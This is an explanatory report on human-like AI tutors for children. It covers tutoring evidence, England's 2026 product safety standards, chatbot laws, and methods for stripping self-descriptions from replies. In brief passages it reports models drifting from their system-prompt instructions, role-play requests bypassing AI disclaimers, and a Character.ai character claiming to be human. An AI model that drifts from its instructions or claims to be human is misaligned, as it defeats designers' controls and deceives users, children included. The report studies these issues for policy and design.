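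Well-designed AI tutors can match human ones over a short period. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent, meaning the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a standard deviation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools, in which Google's LearnLM drafted messages and a human tutor approved, edited or rewrote each one. On every measure of learning, pupils with this supervised tutor did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone.

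If pupils needed a tutor who really cared about them in order to learn, the human tutors should have done better. But neither trial shows whether the AI's manner helped. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* differed in their underlying model and how much reasoning it did, not in whether they sounded like people. Researchers would need four versions of one tutor to separate the effect of its style from the effect of giving answers. Two would give hints and two would give solutions, and only one in each pair would use self-descriptions.

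### What a good test score can miss

A pupil can score well on an exercise and still pick up a bad habit, such as accepting any answer that sounds fluent. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) applies older research on automation to this problem and argues that human-like AI tutors carry serious risks for learners as well as promise. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure pupils' habits. Some direct evidence for the worry comes from the earlier experiments in which children accepted circular explanations from a voice assistant and adults trusted a warmer chatbot more even though its answers were no better. A tutor that asks the pupil to check an answer before moving on might counter the habit, whatever pronoun it uses for itself.

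Pupils who use a conversational tutor may also stop asking people for help. The children in Uppsala often chose ChatGPT over a parent, but the rules made them pick one or the other. The tutoring trials above measured what learners knew, not whether they later asked a teacher or friend for help. A pupil might even ask her teacher more if the tutor gives her a clearer idea of what confuses her.

Learners seem to talk differently when they think their tutor is a machine. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computing students had one session with what they believed was a human tutor and another with what they believed was an AI, though the same human tutor gave the feedback in both. Some participants said they had chatted more casually with the "human" and been more direct and transactional with the "AI". The young children Xu studied also said less to the smart speaker. A more human-like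 tutor might therefore get fuller answers from learners, which could help it find misunderstandings, but it might also lead them to disclose things that a maths tutor doesn't need to know.

### What teachers say

Teachers see pupils over months, while most experiments last under an hour, so teachers may notice changes that a test would miss. In *Should AI Chatbots Simulate Care for Students?*, Sabbaghan (2026) reports that teachers in Alberta, Canada, think chatbots should not simulate care, and argues that this needn't mean banning the technology. Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) is an interview with Phil McRae of the Alberta Teachers' Association about what teachers observe when AI simulates human relationships.

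This is testimony, some of it second-hand. An official who passes on teachers' concerns is more likely to have heard from the worried ones, and no teacher can know how the same class would have turned out without chatbots. Teachers also object to AI for reasons unrelated to its manner. In *AI Has a Place in Education, Just Not in My Classroom*, Shuller, an American teacher of 12- and 13-year-olds, argues for low-tech lessons based on research into reading, an argument that would apply equally to a tutor with no personality.

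### Which features need a tutor that thinks or feels

Evidence suggests that four conversational features help people learn, and a tutor can provide all of them without claiming to have thoughts or feelings. The examples below again use the pupil who typed 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5.

| Feature | Best evidence | Example without such a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Helped children aged about 4 to 7, even with generic replies | "Is 2/5 bigger or smaller than 1/2?" |
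| Feedback that fits the answer | Probably added to the benefit of questions | "Right, it's smaller. So can it be the total?" |
| Hints before solutions | Avoided the exam loss seen with ordinary GPT-4 | "Try cutting both fractions into sixths." |
| Direct address | Helped in short lessons, mainly with older learners | "Imagine you've eaten half of your pizza." |

The case for going further is mostly about motivation. Children who talked with Elinor smiled and laughed more than those who only watched, particularly when she agreed with a correct answer. She said things like "That is a great idea!" and "Yeah I think so too!", but she claims to think only in the second. A discouraged pupil might keep going longer for a tutor that seems pleased with her. The averages in Ginns and colleagues give this little support, because conversational wording made lessons seem friendlier but didn't reliably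 make them more interesting.

A tutor limited to these four features might still seem like a person. Jayathilake and Ma found that certain features encourage children to treat chatbots as human, including help that adjusts to the child. A tutor that identifies exactly where a pupil went wrong and asks the right question next may give her the impression that it has a mind, even if it never says so.

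## Rules for chatbots used by children

In January 2026, England's Department for Education told companies that make AI products for schools to stop presenting their products as people. It objected to the word "I" as well as to names, characters and implied feelings. Most laws elsewhere require companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine, restrict the relationships it can offer, or keep children from using it, but they don't regulate whether it says "I".

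### What England asks of suppliers

England's rules are in the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026). Four of its 13 sections were added in January 2026: cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The rules on self-presentation are in the section on emotional and social development, which applies to products that learners use themselves, such as tutors and writing aids. That section begins with a general rule against anthropomorphising products or implying "emotions, consciousness or personhood, agency or identity", followed by six clauses on what to avoid.

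| Subject | What suppliers should do | Exception | A line that would probably break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | Use function-based phrasing and avoid I-statements | Time-limited role play with a teaching purpose, clearly framed and visually bounded | "I think you added the bottom numbers." |
| Names, descriptions, avatars and characters | Avoid any that could give an impression of personhood, identity or agency | A time-limited task with a teaching purpose that directly needs them, such as role play in language practice | "Meet Pip, your maths friend!" |
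| Self-descriptions and conversational behaviour | Avoid any that could be taken to imply that the product has its own agency | None | "I decided to give you a harder one." |
| Other people's support | Avoid replies that could isolate the learner or undermine support from real people | None | "No one else will understand." |
| Conversation prompts | Keep them to the learning task, and don't draw out personal or emotional disclosures | None | "How are things at home?" |
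| Relationships | Don't try to cultivate personal relationships with users | None | "We make a great team!" |

The lines in the last column are invented, except "No one else will understand", which is one of the department's own examples. The friendlier of the two replies to the pupil who added 1/2 and 1/3 would fail because it contains four I-statements. The plainer reply would pass, even though "This program will check the new answer" is a self-description, because the department objects only to self-descriptions that suggest the product has its own agency. The department's model sentence, "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data", is also a self-description.

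The exceptions are harder to apply. A French tutor could play a waiter who says "I recommend the soup", provided the pupil can see where the scene begins and ends. But the clause on implied agency, read literally, would still forbid this, because recommending a soup is a choice and that clause has no exception for role play. The department is unlikely to have meant to let a character say "I" but not recommend anything, so suppliers will probably assume the exception covers the other clauses too.

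The department doesn't define agency either. If it means having wants of one's own, the clause rules out "I'd love you to try". If it also means pursuing a goal over several steps, the clause would stop a tutor that schedules extra fraction questions from telling the pupil that it does so. The first, narrower meaning fits the rest of the document better, since its list of educational uses includes "AI-powered conversational agents, such as personal tutors and chatbots". The clause covers wording that "could be interpreted" as implying agency, but the department doesn't say by whom. A six-year-old and a 15-year-old may interpret "Let's look at that again" differently.

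Other sections affect a tutor's wording too. Under the section on manipulation, which also covers products for teachers, suppliers should avoid flattery, unjustified confidence and using guilt to motivate. A supplier that deletes "I think" from an uncertain diagnosis must therefore express the doubt some other way. The department's example of flattery, "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!", is uncomfortably close to the "That is a great idea!" with which the cartoon character Elinor praised children's correct answers. The correct answer may be what separates Elinor's praise from flattery, but the standards don't make that distinction.

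According to the section on mental health, responses to a distressed pupil should be "non-validating and non-pathologising" and should always direct the pupil to human help. This rule is sensible if "non-validating" means not endorsing a hopeless belief, but if it means not acknowledging a feeling, it would rule out "That sounds horrible", which many teachers would say.

### Time limits and reports to staff

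The standards also limit how long a pupil can talk to a product. Suppliers should set default time limits and prompt pupils to take breaks. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the product should end the session and stay locked until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. The department doesn't say how long the limits should be, so they could vary widely between products.

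Products should not change how they respond when a pupil tries to leave, and should not keep asking questions that have no teaching purpose. They should also remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships. The suggested reminder, which doesn't mention AI, is "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this".

Staff should receive several kinds of information:

- Teachers get figures on how long each pupil uses the product and how often pupils ask it to do their thinking for them.
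- They also get a measure of each pupil's personal and emotional engagement, which describes the kind of information shared without revealing what the pupil wrote.
- The designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, gets alerts about disclosures or patterns that suggest emotional dependence or possible harm. Signs include repeated greetings and reluctance to end a session.

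A school must enter the safeguarding lead's contact details before the product will work. Some young people confide in chatbots because they expect no adult to find out, but a compliant product may alert one. The standards refer suppliers to a data protection code under which children should be clearly told that someone is monitoring them. A pupil who understands that notice may disclose less, which would protect her privacy but could also hide a problem that staff would want to know about.

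The standards also restrict memory. A product may remember what a pupil types only if the information is directly relevant to learning or needed for monitoring. A chatbot tutor could bring up Tuesday's mistake with denominators, but it would break the rule by saying "Yesterday Maya wasn't speaking to you", even though that remark contains no claim about the tutor.

Under the section on cognitive development, a chatbot should give hints before answers, and a full solution only after the child has made a genuine attempt. The version of GPT-4 that avoided the drop in exam scores in the Turkish trial worked in a similar way, so this rule has better experimental support than the rule on pronouns.

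### Why the department acted, and how far the standards bind

Education Secretary Bridget Phillipson announced the update at a summit in London. She said in *Education Secretary speech at UK AI for Education Summit* that AI that mimics human social cues is "a machine in human's clothing" and can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. She also mentioned high-profile cases that had raised concern about a link between conversational AI and self-harm, and said there was a particular risk to young pupils and those with special educational needs.

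Phillipson said that experts and research supported her claim about social cues, but she named no studies. Some evidence does support it: adults trusted a warmer chatbot slightly more even though its answers were no better, and children trusted the robot Nao less after learning what it lacked. But this evidence concerns a chatbot's whole manner or explicit statements about its mind, whereas the department singles out I-statements. The largest experiment on I-statements found no overall effect on adults' trust.

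*Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides on the standards, shows that they drew on literature reviews, interviews with experts and discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils. Davies, who writes for Connected by Data, which was involved in those discussions, argues in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that pupils' views gave the standards a "powerful mandate". According to Phillipson, pupils valued attention from teachers and time with friends, and didn't want AI to eliminate human connection. That is a good reason to stop a product from displacing teachers, but pupils could hold this view and still not mind an AI tutor that says "I".

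The document is mainly for developers and suppliers, though schools can use it when choosing products. A supplier that uses another developer's language model is still responsible for checking that it meets the standards, even where only that developer can fix a problem. The standards don't cover chatbots that children open at home on their own accounts, so a pupil could use a chatbot that calls itself "this system" in a maths lesson and one that says "I'm always here for you" that evening.

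The Department for Education labels the standards "Guidance", and the text mostly uses "should" and "we expect". A minister's answer to a parliamentary question, *Schools* (Bailey, 2026), is firmer and describes them as safeguards that developers "must meet". Some of the standards overlap with binding law, and the sections on filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance each list relevant regulations. The four new sections list none, so a supplier that ignores the clause on I-statements breaks no law that the department identifies in those sections.

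The January text was still current in September 2026, when the department and the University of Oxford began collecting examples to illustrate it. The university's *Call for Submissions* asked for mock-ups of imaginary products that comply, don't comply or fall in between. The request included "edge cases" that raise questions about interpretation, so officials evidently accept that some clauses are hard to apply.

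In November the department turned to enforcement and began consulting on a certification scheme for educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the department would run the scheme itself and might make participation a legal requirement if too few companies joined. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the plans cover AI tutors and would require companies to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children". The consultation was still open in early December, so no product yet holds a certificate under the scheme.

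Ministers may also want to go further than the standards. On 17 November Tes reported the education minister Paul Waugh's view under the headline *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Taken literally, that conflicts with the standards, which list chatbots among their educational uses. He may have meant general-purpose chatbots rather than tutors designed for schools.

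### What suppliers claim

Third Space Learning sells Skye, a spoken maths tutor for pupils aged seven and over. In its *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards*, the company assesses Skye against all 13 standards and concludes that it meets every one. The company cites "task-oriented language", session limits based on the school timetable, a supervisor in every session and a rule that redirects personal disclosures to a trained adult.

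Skye nevertheless has a name, a voice and an avatar, which Third Space Learning describes as a blue blob with headphones. The company stresses that the avatar is clearly a robot and that Skye always tells pupils it is an AI tutor. That answers the worry that a child will mistake Skye for a human, but the clause on avatars also covers impressions of identity and agency. Many children who knew that a robot or chatbot wasn't alive still thought it could think or choose. The company could argue that a maths lesson is a time-limited task with a teaching purpose, but it would have to show that a character called Skye is directly necessary for the lesson. An assessor could reasonably decide either way, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the seller.

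The rules on I-statements, names and relationships apply only to products that learners use. Two other claims to meet the standards therefore reveal little about self-presentation, because they describe products for teachers. Teachmate (2026) sets out how its platform meets each standard, and says that its chief executive and chief technology officer helped the department develop the standards. Urquhart, in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards*, makes a similar case for Oak National Academy's tools, which include a lesson-planning assistant that can keep its name, Aila, because it is for teachers.

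Davies suspected in January that many tools in schools would not yet meet the new standards, partly because companies build them on models whose training favours flattery and fast answers. The best independent evidence on compliance comes from audits that ended just before the update. The EDDS Institute told a parliamentary committee that it had audited ten widely used educational platforms between September and December 2025. It read their documents, inspected their technology and checked companies' claims against how the products behaved.

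The institute found that companies usually offered policies and paperwork as evidence of compliance, rather than working controls that an auditor could verify. In several cases they couldn't show that they had completed a data protection assessment or had adequate safeguards for children. The institute concluded that schools have no reliable way to tell safe systems from unsafe ones before adopting them.

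These audits used the institute's own framework and did not examine I-statements or avatars. The institute kept the companies anonymous, so nobody can tell whether Skye or any other named product was among the ten. The institute also has an interest in recommending more audits because it conducts them. Still, the institute's finding is a reason to doubt any compliance statement that rests on a company's own account.

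An auditor checking how a chatbot presents itself would need to examine long conversations as well as documents, because most kinds of human-like behaviour that Ibrahim and colleagues counted tended to appear only after the chatbot's first reply.

### Laws that require disclosure

Unlike the English standards, California's SB 243 focuses mainly on whether users know they are talking to software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*, the law covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for certain tasks. A general assistant that a teenager confides in could therefore be covered, while a program that only teaches fractions probably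 would not be, even if it often called itself "I".

Operators must notify users that the software isn't human and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Regulations Approved by California Gov. Newsom* (2025). If they know a user is a minor, they must give additional notifications and limit sexually explicit content. TechInformed's *California passes SB 243* adds that operators must remind children every three hours that they are talking to an AI, and that users who can show that a breach injured them have a limited right to sue. A child who chats for half an hour each evening would never reach the three-hour reminder.

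A similar law in New York has required a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours since November 2025. The European Union's AI Act covers far more products. Since August 2026, its Article 50 has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An explanatory passage in the Act says providers should take account of groups who are vulnerable because of their age, if the system is meant for them. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, also recommends telling children when they are interacting with AI, but its guidance isn't binding.

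All these rules address the belief that a chatbot is human, which is probably not the main misunderstanding among school-age children. A chatbot could tell a child "I'm an AI, and I missed you today" and still satisfy a duty to disclose that it is an AI.

A company's notice at the top of the screen can correctly say that a character is an AI while the character itself claims to be human, as one Character.ai character did in November 2026. The GUARD Act, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would forbid chatbots to claim to be human when a user asks. It would also forbid them to pose as licensed professionals, such as therapists. Unlike the bill, the English standards also rule out implying that a chatbot has emotions or consciousness.

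### Laws that restrict attachment

Some governments regulate the emotional relationship between users and chatbots. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, meaning products that simulate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft allowed these products to seem human but set rules to control the effects. Providers could not make dependence or replacing social contact a design goal, and had to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. In England, the Department for Education instead tells suppliers to schools not to give their products a human-like character.

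American lawmakers have proposed several rules of this kind:

- Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship.
- News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) covers a bill that would require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children.
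- California's AB 1064 would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were not "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, according to ArcaMax.

AB 1064 was the stricter alternative to SB 243. Common Sense Media and another child safety group had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because of its exemptions, while the industry group TechNet opposed it for different reasons. Lecher (2025), in *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*, reported that Newsom had not signed AB 1064 when he announced SB 243. He then vetoed AB 1064. The bill's test would have been hard to meet, because a company can't easily show that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply.

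Rules on emotional engagement can also conflict. In England, products used in schools are expected to detect a pupil's distress. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in education from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover a tutoring chatbot that detects worrying words in typed messages, but it might cover one that detects a shaky voice.

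### Laws that keep children out

The strictest approach is to bar children from certain products. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the state legislature passed S 9051 in June, which would prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. The state's attorney general could seek fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Despite the headline, the bill is not yet law because it still has to go to the governor. The GUARD Act would impose a similar ban nationally and require companies to verify users' ages.

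Congress is divided over how to protect children online. The House passed a package 267 to 117 in June 2026 but left out a "duty of care" that senators consider essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, on addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

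State legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that the resulting patchwork of state laws could complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans as failed ideas from social media regulation, and prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

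Under a ban on companion chatbots, nobody has to judge whether a phrase like "Let's look at that again" implies agency. But the ban must define which products count as companions, and many teenagers confide in general assistants that they first used for homework. A broad definition could take away a useful study tool, while a narrow one could leave teenagers free to confide in the same product as before. Companies must also find out who is under 18, which usually means collecting more information from adults as well as children. This is much less of a problem in schools, which already know their pupils' ages.

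## Removing self-descriptions from a chatbot's replies

A company that doesn't want its tutoring chatbot to produce lines like "I'd love you to try" has to override the underlying model's default behavior. It can instruct the model to avoid such lines, check each reply before the pupil sees it, or train the model further. All three can remove a lot of human-like wording. There is much less evidence about whether users then become less inclined to think of the product as having a mind.

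### What people take out

In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) list 28 kinds of edit that might make a chatbot's output less human-like. Thirteen of them came only from an exercise in which 350 American adults together read 700 chatbot replies, marked whatever seemed human-like and rewrote it. At least one reader found something human-like in about 80% of the replies.

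Some of the edits would suit a tutor better than others.

| Edit | What participants did | Risk in a tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove references to the system itself | Changed "I am Claude" to "This is an AI language model" | Small |
| Remove uncertainty | Turned "Maybe corgi? Probably Chihuahua" into a flat statement about popular pets | Guesses look like facts |
| Remove interest in the user's views | Deleted questions such as "How does this make you feel?" | A broad ban would also remove "How did you get 1/6?" |
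| Remove conversational cues | Deleted "Great!" and avoided "you" | Direct address seems to help in short lessons |
| Remove information nobody asked for | Deleted caveats and elaborations | The pupil may lose the step she needed |
| Correct mistakes | Fixed grammar and arithmetic | None |

The list includes the last edit because some participants thought that making mistakes was human. Participants also added uncertainty to some replies and removed it from others, usually to make the replies more accurate.

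Some edits did not work as intended. One participant changed a chatbot's claim to have been a young teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been "a young AI" in those years. The new wording discloses that the speaker is an AI but still implies that it had a childhood.

Few of these edits are backed by evidence. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues found that only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output tested whether the changes made it seem less human-like. Only four papers explained concretely how to make a change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports that controlled experiments on how language affects people's views of AI are still scarce. The inventory is therefore best read as a list of ideas to test.

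### Instructing the model

The simplest method is to write rules into the system prompt. In *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling*, Miller (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 seven rules to follow when helping programmers. The rules banned the first person, expressions of feeling, hedges, preferences, references to earlier conversation, chatty phrasing and pleasantries. Miller ran 30 software tasks 13 times each with the rules and 13 times without, for a total of 780 two-turn conversations.

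A word search found 1,233 human-like markers in the replies written without the rules and 33 in those written with them. First-person words fell from 735 to one. The replies were also 49% shorter, and Miller did not check whether they had lost anything useful. A tutor following the same rules might leave out explanations.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested two versions of Gemini on adults. The less human-like version was instructed not to use first-person pronouns, express feelings, empathise with users or validate their feelings. Users may still see something human in a model that follows such rules.

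| Scale, from 1 to 5 | Told to seem human | Told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like to human-like | 3.99 | 3.01 |
| Artificial to lifelike | 3.97 | 3.06 |
| Unconscious to conscious | 3.83 | 3.23 |

The restricted version scored around the middle of each scale, not near the machine-like end. Participants also wrote a short paragraph describing their chatbot. By an automated measure, a typical description of the restricted version was still about three times as likely to fit a human as a non-human thing, compared with four times for the other version.

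Other experiments with adults suggest that a chatbot's style changes some impressions more than others. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight chatbot designs and found that human-like writing did most to make a chatbot seem human, but the effect was small, with the design accounting for under 2% of the variation in people's ratings. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), a study in several countries, people rated the most human-like chatbot as more "humanlike" than the least human-like one, but not significantly more conscious, intelligent or competent. A plainer style may therefore make a tutor seem less human without changing whether a child thinks it has a mind.

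Models also tend to follow their system prompts less closely as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes evidence that models can depart from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) adds that this result came from LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talking to itself, so eight rounds is a poor guide to current tutors. The direction of the change matters more than its speed, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models playing an assigned character gradually moved back towards their default behaviour. A tutor instructed to be plain would probably return to a friendly assistant's style, with phrases such as "I'd love you to try".

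A model can also drift from its usual assistant character when users confide in it or ask about its nature. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that three models stayed much closer to that character when simulated users asked for help with coding or writing. The user's latest message predicted well how far a model had drifted, so a single upsetting message from a pupil might affect the model's character more than 20 questions about fractions.

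The instructions can also go missing. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) cites reports that several programs for running AI agents dropped the system prompt when a user resumed an earlier session. A tutor with this fault could become much chattier when a pupil reopened an earlier lesson.

### Checking and rewriting each reply

A company can also filter the model's replies before the pupil sees them. The filter might search replies for "I" and "we", or use a second model to judge them, and then send flagged replies back for rewriting. Miller recommends automatic scanning as a backup because a prompt makes human-like wording less likely but can't rule it out.

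Word searches find pronouns reliably but are poor at finding almost anything else. For example, most of the hedges left in Miller's replies were phrases such as "could be shorter", which described code rather than uncertainty in the system's answer.

A second model can take account of context, but it is weakest on the wording most likely to encourage attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of three AI judges with those of human raters, and found that precision was 0.91 for claims to a personal history but only 0.64 for empathy. The human raters agreed about empathy only 56% of the time, so a company would have to define empathy before filtering it out.

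Adding a disclaimer is easier than rewriting a reply, but it leaves the rest of the reply unchanged. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* found that chatbots gave disclaimers and frequently used human-like expressions in the same conversations, and that role-play requests were particularly effective at bypassing the disclaimers.

### Training the model further

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, changed the model itself. They needed a way to score how human a text sounds, so they used an older language model, GPT-2, to estimate how likely the text is to follow "he said" or "she said" rather than "it said":

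score = log [P("he said" or "she said" + text) ÷ P("it said" + text)]

"Hello!" scores above zero because people say it far more often than things do. A line of computer code scores below zero.

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B, a small model, to favour lower-scoring replies, using 500 pairs in which people had preferred the reply with the lower score. Training took three hours on one graphics processor and lowered the average score of the model's replies. Annotators then compared 500 pairs of replies from the new and original models. They preferred the new model's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who preferred the new replies often found them more concise. One disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry", because AIs don't feel things. Others preferred the original replies because they were friendlier.

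These results suggest that many adults wouldn't miss the human-like tone, but they don't show how a discouraged nine-year-old would feel about losing it. The method is also a limited safeguard because it makes human-like sentences rarer but doesn't rule any out. The score measures tone, so a reply could still include a calmly worded claim that the chatbot cares.

Further training can also add human-like behaviour that nobody asked for. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, warn that it may be hard to train in one human-like trait without the rest. A company that trains its tutor to be encouraging may therefore end up with one that also claims to be proud.

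Lu and colleagues tried to stop a model from drifting away from its usual assistant character by keeping its internal activity within its normal range while it wrote. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, this prevented harmful replies that the unaltered model gave. The method could help stop a tutor from turning into a companion, but it wouldn't make the tutor's self-presentation less human-like, because the usual assistant character already says "I".

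### Six turns about fractions

A lot depends on which words a company removes, as this invented lesson shows. The pupil begins with 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. She then works out that 1/2 is 3/6 but writes 1/3 as 1/6, says she is rubbish at maths, reaches 5/6 and asks for another question. Finally she gets 7/12 and says she has to go. The table shows the tutor's six replies in three versions. The second version only replaces the first person with "this program". The third also removes claims to feel, care or want.

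| Turn | Original | Pronouns replaced | Feeling, caring and wanting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I can see what you did there! I think you added the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. I'd love you to try cutting both fractions into sixths first. I'll be here when you've got an answer." | "This program can see what you did there! It thinks you added the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. It would love you to try cutting both fractions into sixths first. It will be here when you've got an answer." | "This program can see what you did there! It thinks you added the bottom numbers as well as the top ones. Try cutting both fractions into sixths first." |
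| 2 | "Yes, 1/2 is 3/6. I'm not sure how you got 1/6 for the other one. How many sixths fit into 1/3?" | "Yes, 1/2 is 3/6. This program isn't sure how you got 1/6 for the other one. How many sixths fit into 1/3?" | No further change |
| 3 | "I'm sad to hear that! Lots of people find fractions hard. We'll get through this together. If a pizza has six slices, how many are in a third of it?" | "This program is sad to hear that! Lots of people find fractions hard. You and this program will get through this together. If a pizza has six slices, how many are in a third of it?" | "Lots of people find fractions hard. If a pizza has six slices, how many are in a third of it?" |
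| 4 | "Yes, 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6! I'm so proud of you. We make a great team!" | "Yes, 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6! This program is so proud of you. You and this program make a great team!" | "Yes, 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6!" |
| 5 | "I remember you found 1/4 + 1/3 hard on Tuesday, so I want you to try it again. What size pieces would work for both?" | "This program remembers you found 1/4 + 1/3 hard on Tuesday, so it wants you to try it again. What size pieces would work for both?" | "This program remembers you found 1/4 + 1/3 hard on Tuesday. Try it again. What size pieces would work for both?" |
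| 6 | "That's right, 7/12. I'll miss you! I've saved both sums for Thursday." | "That's right, 7/12. This program will miss you! It has saved both sums for Thursday." | "That's right, 7/12. This program has saved both sums for Thursday." |

Ibrahim and colleagues and *Not What, But How* both separate desires, emotions and agency, and the cue categories in the count below loosely follow theirs. Someone else might sort a few phrases differently.

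| Cue | Original | Pronouns replaced | Feeling, caring and wanting removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person words | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims to think, notice or remember | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claims to feel | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claims to care or keep the pupil company | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claims to want something | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Claims to have done something | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sympathy that mentions no speaker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
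| Questions to the pupil | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Replacing the pronouns removes all 13 first-person words but leaves the claims attached to them. A search for "I" and "we" would find nothing in the second version, even though it still includes the claim that the program will miss the child. The second version may even be stranger than the original, because "I'm so proud of you" could be read as a figure of speech, while "This program is so proud of you" draws attention to who is supposed to be proud.

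The third version drops the claims most likely to make a child feel responsible for the tutor. It keeps the mathematics and some sympathy, since "Lots of people find fractions hard" doesn't mention the tutor. But the tutor still claims to see, think, be unsure and remember. Those claims suggest agency, which children attributed to the SmartBot more readily than feelings.

A careful editor could also rewrite those four claims, but the tutor would still identify where the pupil went wrong, ask a question about the mistake and refer to Tuesday's lesson. These behaviours may suggest a mind however the replies are worded.

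### What plainer wording costs

Much of the awkwardness of avoiding "I" comes from replacing it with another speaker. In *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, Cooperman (2026) describes asking ChatGPT why chatbots use the word. ChatGPT defended "I" by offering "This language model cannot answer that" as the clumsy alternative to "I don't know". Cooperman instead leaves out the speaker, with lines such as "Try another approach". This is good editing advice, but her larger claim, that a single letter is to blame for people's obsessions with chatbots and for children's suicides, goes far beyond the evidence on the pronoun.

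Losing plain admissions of doubt is a more serious problem. Miller's rules forbid "not sure if" because it implies that someone is unsure, and recommend "unverified" instead. A nine-year-old may not understand that word, though a programmer will. If the model drops the hedge altogether, the pupil may mistake a guess for a fact.

Removing "I" from a chatbot's replies can also hide who is responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that phrases such as "AI makes a decision" obscure the people and companies behind a system, and advises lawmakers to name them. The same advice suits a tutoring chatbot. Replacing "I've taken a mark off" with "A mark has been deducted" avoids naming the wrong party but leaves the right one unnamed. Even the English standards' model phrase, "this system generates suggestions", doesn't mention the company.

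Better rewrites are usually possible, as these examples show (Acorn Maths is an invented company).

| Original | Poor replacement | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "I think you added the bottom numbers." | "The bottom numbers were added." | "You probably added the bottom numbers." |
| "I'm not sure how you got 1/6." | "The origin of 1/6 is unverified." | "How did you get 1/6?" |
| "I don't know." | "This language model cannot answer that." | "There isn't enough information here to answer that. Try asking your teacher." |
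| "I've saved both sums." | "Both sums have been saved." | "Acorn Maths has saved both sums, and your teacher can see them." |

Replacements also have to be true. A tutor that stores mistakes and schedules practice can accurately tell a child "This program saves your wrong answers and sets more questions like them". Statements about feelings are harder to get right. Miller's prompt describes the model as having "No preferences, intentions, or feelings", but experts disagree about whether anyone can know that. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. The article also reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. If Suleyman is right, "This program has no feelings" is true,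 and a vaguer answer could leave a child worrying about the tutor for no reason. If Anthropic's uncertainty is justified, the sentence claims too much. A tutor could avoid the dispute with "This is a computer program, not a person, and looking after it isn't your job", which is reasonable on either view. That might reassure a child less than a flat denial would, since the robot that reduced children's attachment in the Amsterdam experiments stated that it lacked human capacities.

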